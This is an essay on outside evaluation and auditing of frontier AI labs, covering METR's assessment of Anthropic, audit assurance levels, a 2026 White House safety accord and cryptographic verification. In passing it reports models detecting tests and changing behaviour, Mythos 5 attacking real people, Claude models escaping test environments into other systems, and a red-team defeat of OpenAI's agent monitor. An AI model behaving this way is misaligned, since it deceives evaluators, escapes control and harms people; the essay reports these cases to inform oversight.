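*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why outside evaluators need more access than the public has. The safeguards on a released model hide what it could do without them, and limits on the number of requests may keep evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. Testing after release also means that customers have already been exposed to any danger the evaluators find.

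Before release, a developer can give evaluators "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers but not look inside the model. This is much more useful if the developer turns off the filters and supplies a version that does not refuse requests, because evaluators want to know what someone who got past the safeguards would have. A model that declines to explain a dangerous procedure may still be able to explain it. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, also helps evaluators tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability.

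Evaluators with "grey-box" access see some of a model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. Those with "white-box" access see everything, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Information and time matter too. Evaluators who know how a developer tested and protected a model can look for what its staff missed. The time they get before a release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels:

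- AL1: black-box access and minimal information, possibly enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk;
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability;
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a release that depends on the results.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards the code mentions: AL1 matches "best practice", AL2 matches "the state of the art" and AL3 matches something more innovative. Regulators may read the code differently.

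All three levels concern testing a single model. To check what a company says about itself, an outsider needs access to its documents and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Reviewers in that position can judge whether a company's argument follows from its evidence, but they have to trust that the evidence is accurate.

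Outside review of a company's risk report can still be useful. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR found that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR later found something close to this.

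The deepest access includes internal models and data. METR has tested unreleased models at four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google), according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies also let it read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried from inside OpenAI to defeat the system it uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that they would have been unlikely to find by reading OpenAI's description of the system. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR has not verified this.

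### What access puts at risk

Anyone who breaks into an evaluator's systems might see the company secrets that the evaluator can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, sets out such dangers. Its Access–Risk Matrix sets six types of access against seven risks and gives each risk an indicative severity. The types of access range from sending queries to seeing model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure.

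| Risk | How it could arise from an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone uses the model's outputs to build a similar one |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance while training it further |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A method for getting past the safeguards leaks |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator leaves confidential material where outsiders can reach it |
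| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's password or access key |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's account keeps working after the job ends |

Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. A matrix lets a developer and an evaluator discuss one combination at a time. For example, a developer that fears theft can let evaluators study activations through a controlled interface without giving them the weights.

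The severity ratings come from expert judgement rather than a count of break-ins. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and individual consultations involving 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project, and because it decides who may test its own models, it has an interest in how dangerous access appears. But the framework is meant to make secure access easier to grant, and evaluators helped write it.

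Outside evaluators can expose a company's secrets even without a security breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. People who review several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The suggested safeguards, which other industries already use, are accounts that expire automatically, rooms where people may read documents but not remove them, and logs of who opened which file. Protected hardware might eventually let evaluators test a model without seeing its secrets.

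METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information. The incidents correspond to credential compromise and accidental exposure in the matrix, and they occurred when METR was about to receive some of Anthropic's most closely held data.

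### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

How much confidence a check deserves depends on more than access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to describe that confidence. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, an independent body rigorously verifies a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. It does both using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Companies already give financial auditors similar access to their financial records.

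An audit of this kind covers the whole company, because a model can cause harm without being released. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far outsiders can rely on the result.

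| Level | What the auditors do | What confidence it gives | Who should reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | Conclusions about that system, provided the company was honest | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Broader conclusions that depend less on the company's word | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
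| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Higher confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |
| AAL-4 | Check thoroughly enough to withstand a company that is trying to deceive them | Auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |

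AAL-1 is the highest level anyone in the industry currently reaches, according to Brundage and colleagues. A company could give evaluators white-box access to a model and still reach only AAL-1 if the evaluators had to take its word that customers would get the same model. A government that suspects a foreign company of cheating would want AAL-4. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to make the two highest levels possible.

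Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. The paper proposes that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. It also proposes combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or a serious incident.

Many of the paper's authors, including three from METR, are employed by organisations that do or promote this kind of work, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the demand for audits.

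### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic went further than most companies in 2026. In September it promised to let evaluators in, and in October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team had six members, with company hardware and office space. They could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

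By then, METR was well into its most ambitious study of the company. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

They saw measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staffing figures and the company's forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, highlights another useful piece of data, the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. An outsider who watches only public releases can't tell how long a model has been helping to build the next one.

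METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's own records. This is more than AAL-1 usually involves, but it would not necessarily expose a company that had falsified its records.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of their case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

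The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

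Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise the same pace as before. When unreleased internal models are included, a lasting acceleration looks more likely.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

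Anthropic's researchers gave mixed accounts. One said that each idea used to take a day or two to implement and that people now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the training run.

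### What the August risk report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

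When METR worked through the private figures, one leading indicator pointed to acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by describing the result as roughly two. This mattered because Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration was a factor of two, and a reader of the public report could reasonably have thought the company was some way short of it.

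METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about how close the company had come to its warning threshold, and METR could see the problem only because it had both versions. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review appeared, though the review may not have been the reason.

### What a reader can conclude from a redacted audit

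Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. As a result, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the missing subjects in a table, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

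A reader can be fairly confident that informed outsiders looked at the private data and thought the acceleration was real. Anthropic also allowed METR to criticise its risk report in public, which makes it less likely that the company dictated the other conclusions. This is stronger evidence of independence for the criticism than for the headline figure, because a doubling in the pace of research worries regulators but may impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time.

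Readers can't check whether "about twice" best summarizes the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another team might have settled on a different number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be METR's most important finding for policy, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

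The assessment also covered only one company and only tasks with clear answers, so it provides little evidence on open-ended work or whether the models are safe.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the general problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and anyone could tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one. Cotra also doubts that auditors should concentrate on verifying companies' claims, because most claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to prove or disprove. METR's assessment produced new evidence, as Cotra recommends, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the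 parts that mattered most.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is respectable for a company that wants the industry to slow down, because a detailed account of how to speed up research would help everyone do it. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything a company would rather keep from its competitors. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. This time METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

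A redaction that readers know about is much better than a veto, because after a veto readers can't tell whether a review was suppressed or never written. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic could have blocked publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The invented payoffs in the first section show how much an auditor's freedom to publish could matter. In that example, a party that is sure its rival will keep its promise keeps its own when the chance of exposure times the penalty is at least 1. Suppose the penalty is 2 and an auditor would find a breach 80 per cent of the time. If the auditor can always publish the finding, the expected penalty is 1.6, which is enough. If the company would suppress half of all damaging reports, the chance of exposure with the same auditor falls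 to 40 per cent and the expected penalty to 0.8, which is too low.

More people could see the evidence without Anthropic giving it to its competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the material. METR could also publish a cryptographic hash of the redacted passages, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws. If Anthropic released the passages in a few years, anyone could then check that they had not been changed.

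### Auditors who depend on the company they check

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It had recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it did not need the company's money. But it can return only with Anthropic's permission and, according to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

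The company also has some control over what evaluators examine. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Knowing the split would have been very useful to outsiders judging Anthropic's later promises to put more effort into safety.

Job prospects can also tie evaluators to developers, because the field is small and many of the people qualified to audit a developer could also work for one. One member of METR's team had discussed a position at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

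Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Share ownership and financial dependence are easy to check, but operational independence is harder to achieve for a team that works in Anthropic's offices and uses its computers. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the question of independence the day after the arrangement became public.

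METR's criticism of Anthropic has not obviously harmed METR so far. In May, METR said that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, involving a well-funded nonprofit and a company that had publicly committed to outside scrutiny. A commercial auditor that depends on fees would have more to lose, and a less willing developer could hire a different auditor.

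Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against this:

- auditors disclose all their financial relationships with developers;
- every audit uses standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor;
- people wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction;
- auditors get at least some of their income from sources other than the companies they audit;
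- a new body accredits auditors and can take accreditation away, much as a US oversight board supervises the accountants of listed companies.

Auditors still depend on companies for access, and only a law or a contract that gives them a right to enter could change that. The shortage of auditors will also get worse soon, because the companies that signed the White House accord have to hire some by December 31.

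### Models that suspect a test

Even an independent evaluator with every kind of access may get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes a similar trend at OpenAI.

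The 96 per cent figure doesn't mean the model was certain it was being tested, or that it changed its behaviour each time. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and badly half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, evaluators will see bad behaviour in only 2 per cent of them. They have a 67 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 runs, and a 13 per cent chance even in 100. If the model stops suspecting a test once customers use it for real work, it could behave badly half the time.

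Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as happened in the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a British test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

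Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to treat the situation as unreal. This is sensible because a model that is careless about what is real may make the same mistake outside a test. But the advice doesn't help evaluators interpret good behaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference.

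More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data or odd responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. But the British institute found that several properties that let one AI system monitor another are getting weaker. The usual method relies partly on the monitored model's written reasoning.

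An audit that draws on company records is less exposed to this problem, because a model that suspects a test can adjust its answers but can't change how many people Anthropic hired or when its staff began using a new model. Logs of ordinary work inside the company may also show how a model behaves outside tests, though an outsider can read them only if the company agrees.

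## The White House accord of September 2026

Outside audits of AI companies have mostly depended on each company's willingness to let auditors in. On September 29, 2026, six companies jointly promised to hire outside auditors when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The accord has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Its title uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), but the accord isn't limited to AI that surpasses people.

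### What the companies promised

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. The dates in the table came two months later.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats; ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
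| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31 |

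The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The clause on hacking followed a run of incidents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that several of the accord's practices were in place before anyone signed it, and that such controls had failed to stop the Hugging Face break-in. The first layer of controls therefore adds little, and the promise to have someone check whether the controls work is more useful.

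The board committee could also matter, because an internal team can't do much if the executives it reports to ignore it. Under the accord, the team's reports also go to independent directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

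But the accord requires the internal team and the outside auditor to check only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether what the company intended is adequate. Suppose a company logs every time a model under test reaches the internet, and its staff read the log once a week. An auditor could truthfully report that this control was operating as intended, even though a model could do a great deal of damage between readings. Auditors of financial controls normally also check whether a control is well designed.

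### The task force and its dates

The accord created no body to oversee it, but Trump announced one a few days later, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".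 David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, said when the accord was signed that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. So the council isn't a neutral judge of whether self-regulation is enough, though it may still write a critical report.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening on X. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor". Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet, which is a weaker commitment even though a board meeting is probably the easiest item on the list to arrange.

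The dates are also in an awkward order, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for that auditor to check. The auditor might help write the standards, but it would then be assessing its own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before any audit had begun.

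### The accord against the four tests

The December dates made the accord much more specific, because by New Year there will be little room to dispute whether an auditor has a contract. But the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean a firm that spends a week sending prompts to one model or a team that spends months going through company records. The companies could have used Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels to promise a particular depth of audit, but the accord sets no minimum depth and doesn't specify what the auditors may see. The "minimum internal standards" due in January could be a common set or six different ones.

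People who sell audits have complained loudest about the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI audits and would gain if the companies had to use accredited auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect those who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". The auditors' argument is self-interested but sound, because nothing in the accord stops a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. However, requiring conventional accreditation could exclude specialists such as METR, who may know far more about frontier models than an accredited security firm does.

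Outsiders will be able to see some breaches. The companies agreed to announce their roadmaps, so a missing one will be obvious, and reporters will ask who the auditors are. But outsiders may not learn what the auditors find, because the findings go to the board committee and the accord does not require a company to publish them or send them to a regulator. Although the accord is meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, a company could announce that it had completed an independent audit without disclosing that the auditor had found a failed control and the board had accepted the failure.

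Breaching the accord has very few consequences. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Nobody has announced a penalty for a missed date, so even an auditor who caught every breach would deter very little.

Other rules could partly make up for the missing penalty, depending on what a company chooses to put in writing. A large developer that included the accord's controls in the safety framework it publishes under California law would be legally required to apply them. A listed company that falsely told investors it had complied would risk a lawsuit.

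The six companies bound by the accord also have the most control over its terms. They will write the updated standards at their regular meetings, and they agreed on the December dates with the administration, which can agree to postpone them. The accord is still slightly stricter than a safety policy that one company can revise alone, because a company that wanted weaker standards would have to explain itself to five rivals. But those rivals may agree to weaker standards if all of them benefit.

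### How companies kept the 2023 promises

In July 2023, President Biden secured similar voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the commitments "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All six of the accord's signatories except xAI had made these earlier commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had also made them, did not sign the 2026 accord.

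There were eight commitments. The companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, and have outsiders do so;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- do research on risks to society;
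- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published scoring. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applies them to all 16 companies. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

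The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, or four. Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, tended to score higher. The forum's six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Most of the accord's signatories therefore have better than average records.

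The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points, though some of the eleven largely did not develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. None of the accord's four layers deals specifically with theft of weights.

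These scores measure what companies documented, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. The 17 per cent could therefore be much too low. The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside tests, so a company that described its practices too favourably still got the point. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without them.

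More than two years after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, nobody outside the companies could tell how well they had kept them, because the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose new model merely matched its best competitor's had arguably promised nothing about that model.

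Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report from each company six months later. The accord makes an important improvement on the 2023 commitments: it requires outside auditors and now has dates for hiring them. It is weaker on public reporting, which was one of the eight promises in 2023. No company has to report anything at the end of March 2027, six months after the signing.

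### The case for a voluntary accord

The administration's main argument is that cooperation works better than regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance made that case on the day of the signing. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety "is how trust is earned", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

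Speed is the accord's best feature. Models are already breaking out of test environments, so a weak check this winter may be more useful than a strong one in 2028. If the companies meet their deadlines, all six will have auditors about three months after signing. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it, and Congress had passed no comparable law by early December.

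Flexibility is another advantage. Wang and colleagues are not enthusiastic about voluntary measures, but they accept that such measures let companies try different approaches and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. This matters for AI audits because nobody yet knows how to do them very well, and a statute written in 2026 could easily have required tests that a model would recognise as tests.

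The accord could also make the companies trust one another more, but probably not by much while the auditors' findings stay private.

### The case against

Critics of voluntary rules argue that companies drop them when they become expensive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), published five months before the accord, assessed AI companies' voluntary commitments on six dimensions and rated them "failing" on four and "strained" on the other two. Companies have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions, and when one lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The accord's board committees are a forum of a kind, but their members owe their duties to the company. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. That illusion could do harm if it persuaded Congress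 that the problem was under control.

The accord is less secret than the June framework on covered models. Trump posted the accord online the day he signed it, whereas the coalition whose letter ARI hosts had to ask the president for the framework's text. How each company carries out the accord remains private.

The most serious worry may be political favouritism. A law sets out in advance what a company must do and what happens if it doesn't, whereas under the accord the consequences of missing a date depend on how the administration feels about the company. This matters particularly to Anthropic after the Pentagon's supply-chain label and the June recall, because the administration might punish Anthropic for a delay that it would forgive in a friendlier company.

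The federal body best placed to give a technical opinion has also come under pressure. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report about the testing institute CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The AP's sources said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. This doesn't prove that anyone has interfered with a test, but a company that did badly in one could now more plausibly blame politics, and one that did well would get less credit.

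The accord is compatible with legislation, and its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and two months later outlined a federal law. Some states have already acted, including Illinois, which has passed S.B. 315. ML Strategies describes it as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. Two weeks before the accord, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveyed other plans for outside assessment, including state and federal bills and industry proposals.

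A year of voluntary audits could improve those laws by showing legislators what auditors can find and what access they need, but only if someone outside the companies sees the results. The six signatories could arrange this in January, without waiting for Congress, by publishing who each auditor is, what it may examine, when it will finish and who will read its report.

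## Checking a claim about a model without revealing its secrets

Six companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31. These auditors may see much confidential material, and everyone else will have to trust their findings. Cryptography and specially designed chips offer another way to check some claims. A computer runs a test that both sides have approved and reveals only the result.

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company won't hand over the model's weights, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The institute wants to keep its questions secret, because the company could train the model to answer them well. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that questions about weapons may themselves contain dangerous knowledge. Each side is willing to run the test on its own computer but doesn't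 trust the other's.

Until recently, one side always had to risk exposing its secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Often the evaluator takes this risk by sending questions to the developer's servers under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets. Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

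### A hash as a sealed envelope

The simplest tool is the hash, which Anthropic used in April to show that it already knew about unfixed software flaws. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string starting with 2cf24dba. "Hello" with a capital H gives a completely different one, starting with 185f8db3. Someone who publishes the hash of a file can keep the file secret, but can't replace it later without others noticing.

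A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights on the day an evaluator tests it. If a regulator later obtains the weights the developer is using, it can compute their hash and check whether it matches the published one.

A short file can sometimes be guessed from its hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the word "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the word before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until it's time to reveal the result.

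Matching hashes show that two files are identical, assuming that nobody can construct two different files with the same hash. They don't show that the contents are true, or that a company uses the model it sealed.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's machine without letting the machine's operator read the data. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it. An engineer who inspected the machine's main memory would therefore find only scrambled data. The protected part of the machine is called an enclave. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when it stops.

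This secrecy is useless if the operator can run a different program in the enclave, such as one that sends everything to the operator. Attestation addresses this problem by having the hardware sign a statement identifying the program it is running.

1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software that it loads.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it.
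3. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The evaluator also supplies a random number that the statement must include, so that the operator can't reuse an old one.
4. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed on, and sends its questions only if they all match.

The last step works best when the source code is public and anyone who rebuilds it gets an identical file. Otherwise, the evaluator knows the machine is running some fixed program but can't be sure what the program does.

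Trask, Messing and colleagues illustrate the method with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. One of them starts it in an enclave, and both check the attestation before typing in their balances. The program matters as much as the enclave, because one that reported the difference between the balances would let each millionaire work out the other's.

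Attestation proves which software the machine loaded, if the chip is genuine and its built-in secrets have not leaked. To trust that the machine also keeps data secret, both sides must believe that the agreed software has no serious flaws and that the chip maker won't conspire with the machine's operator.

### The trial with Anthropic and the British institute

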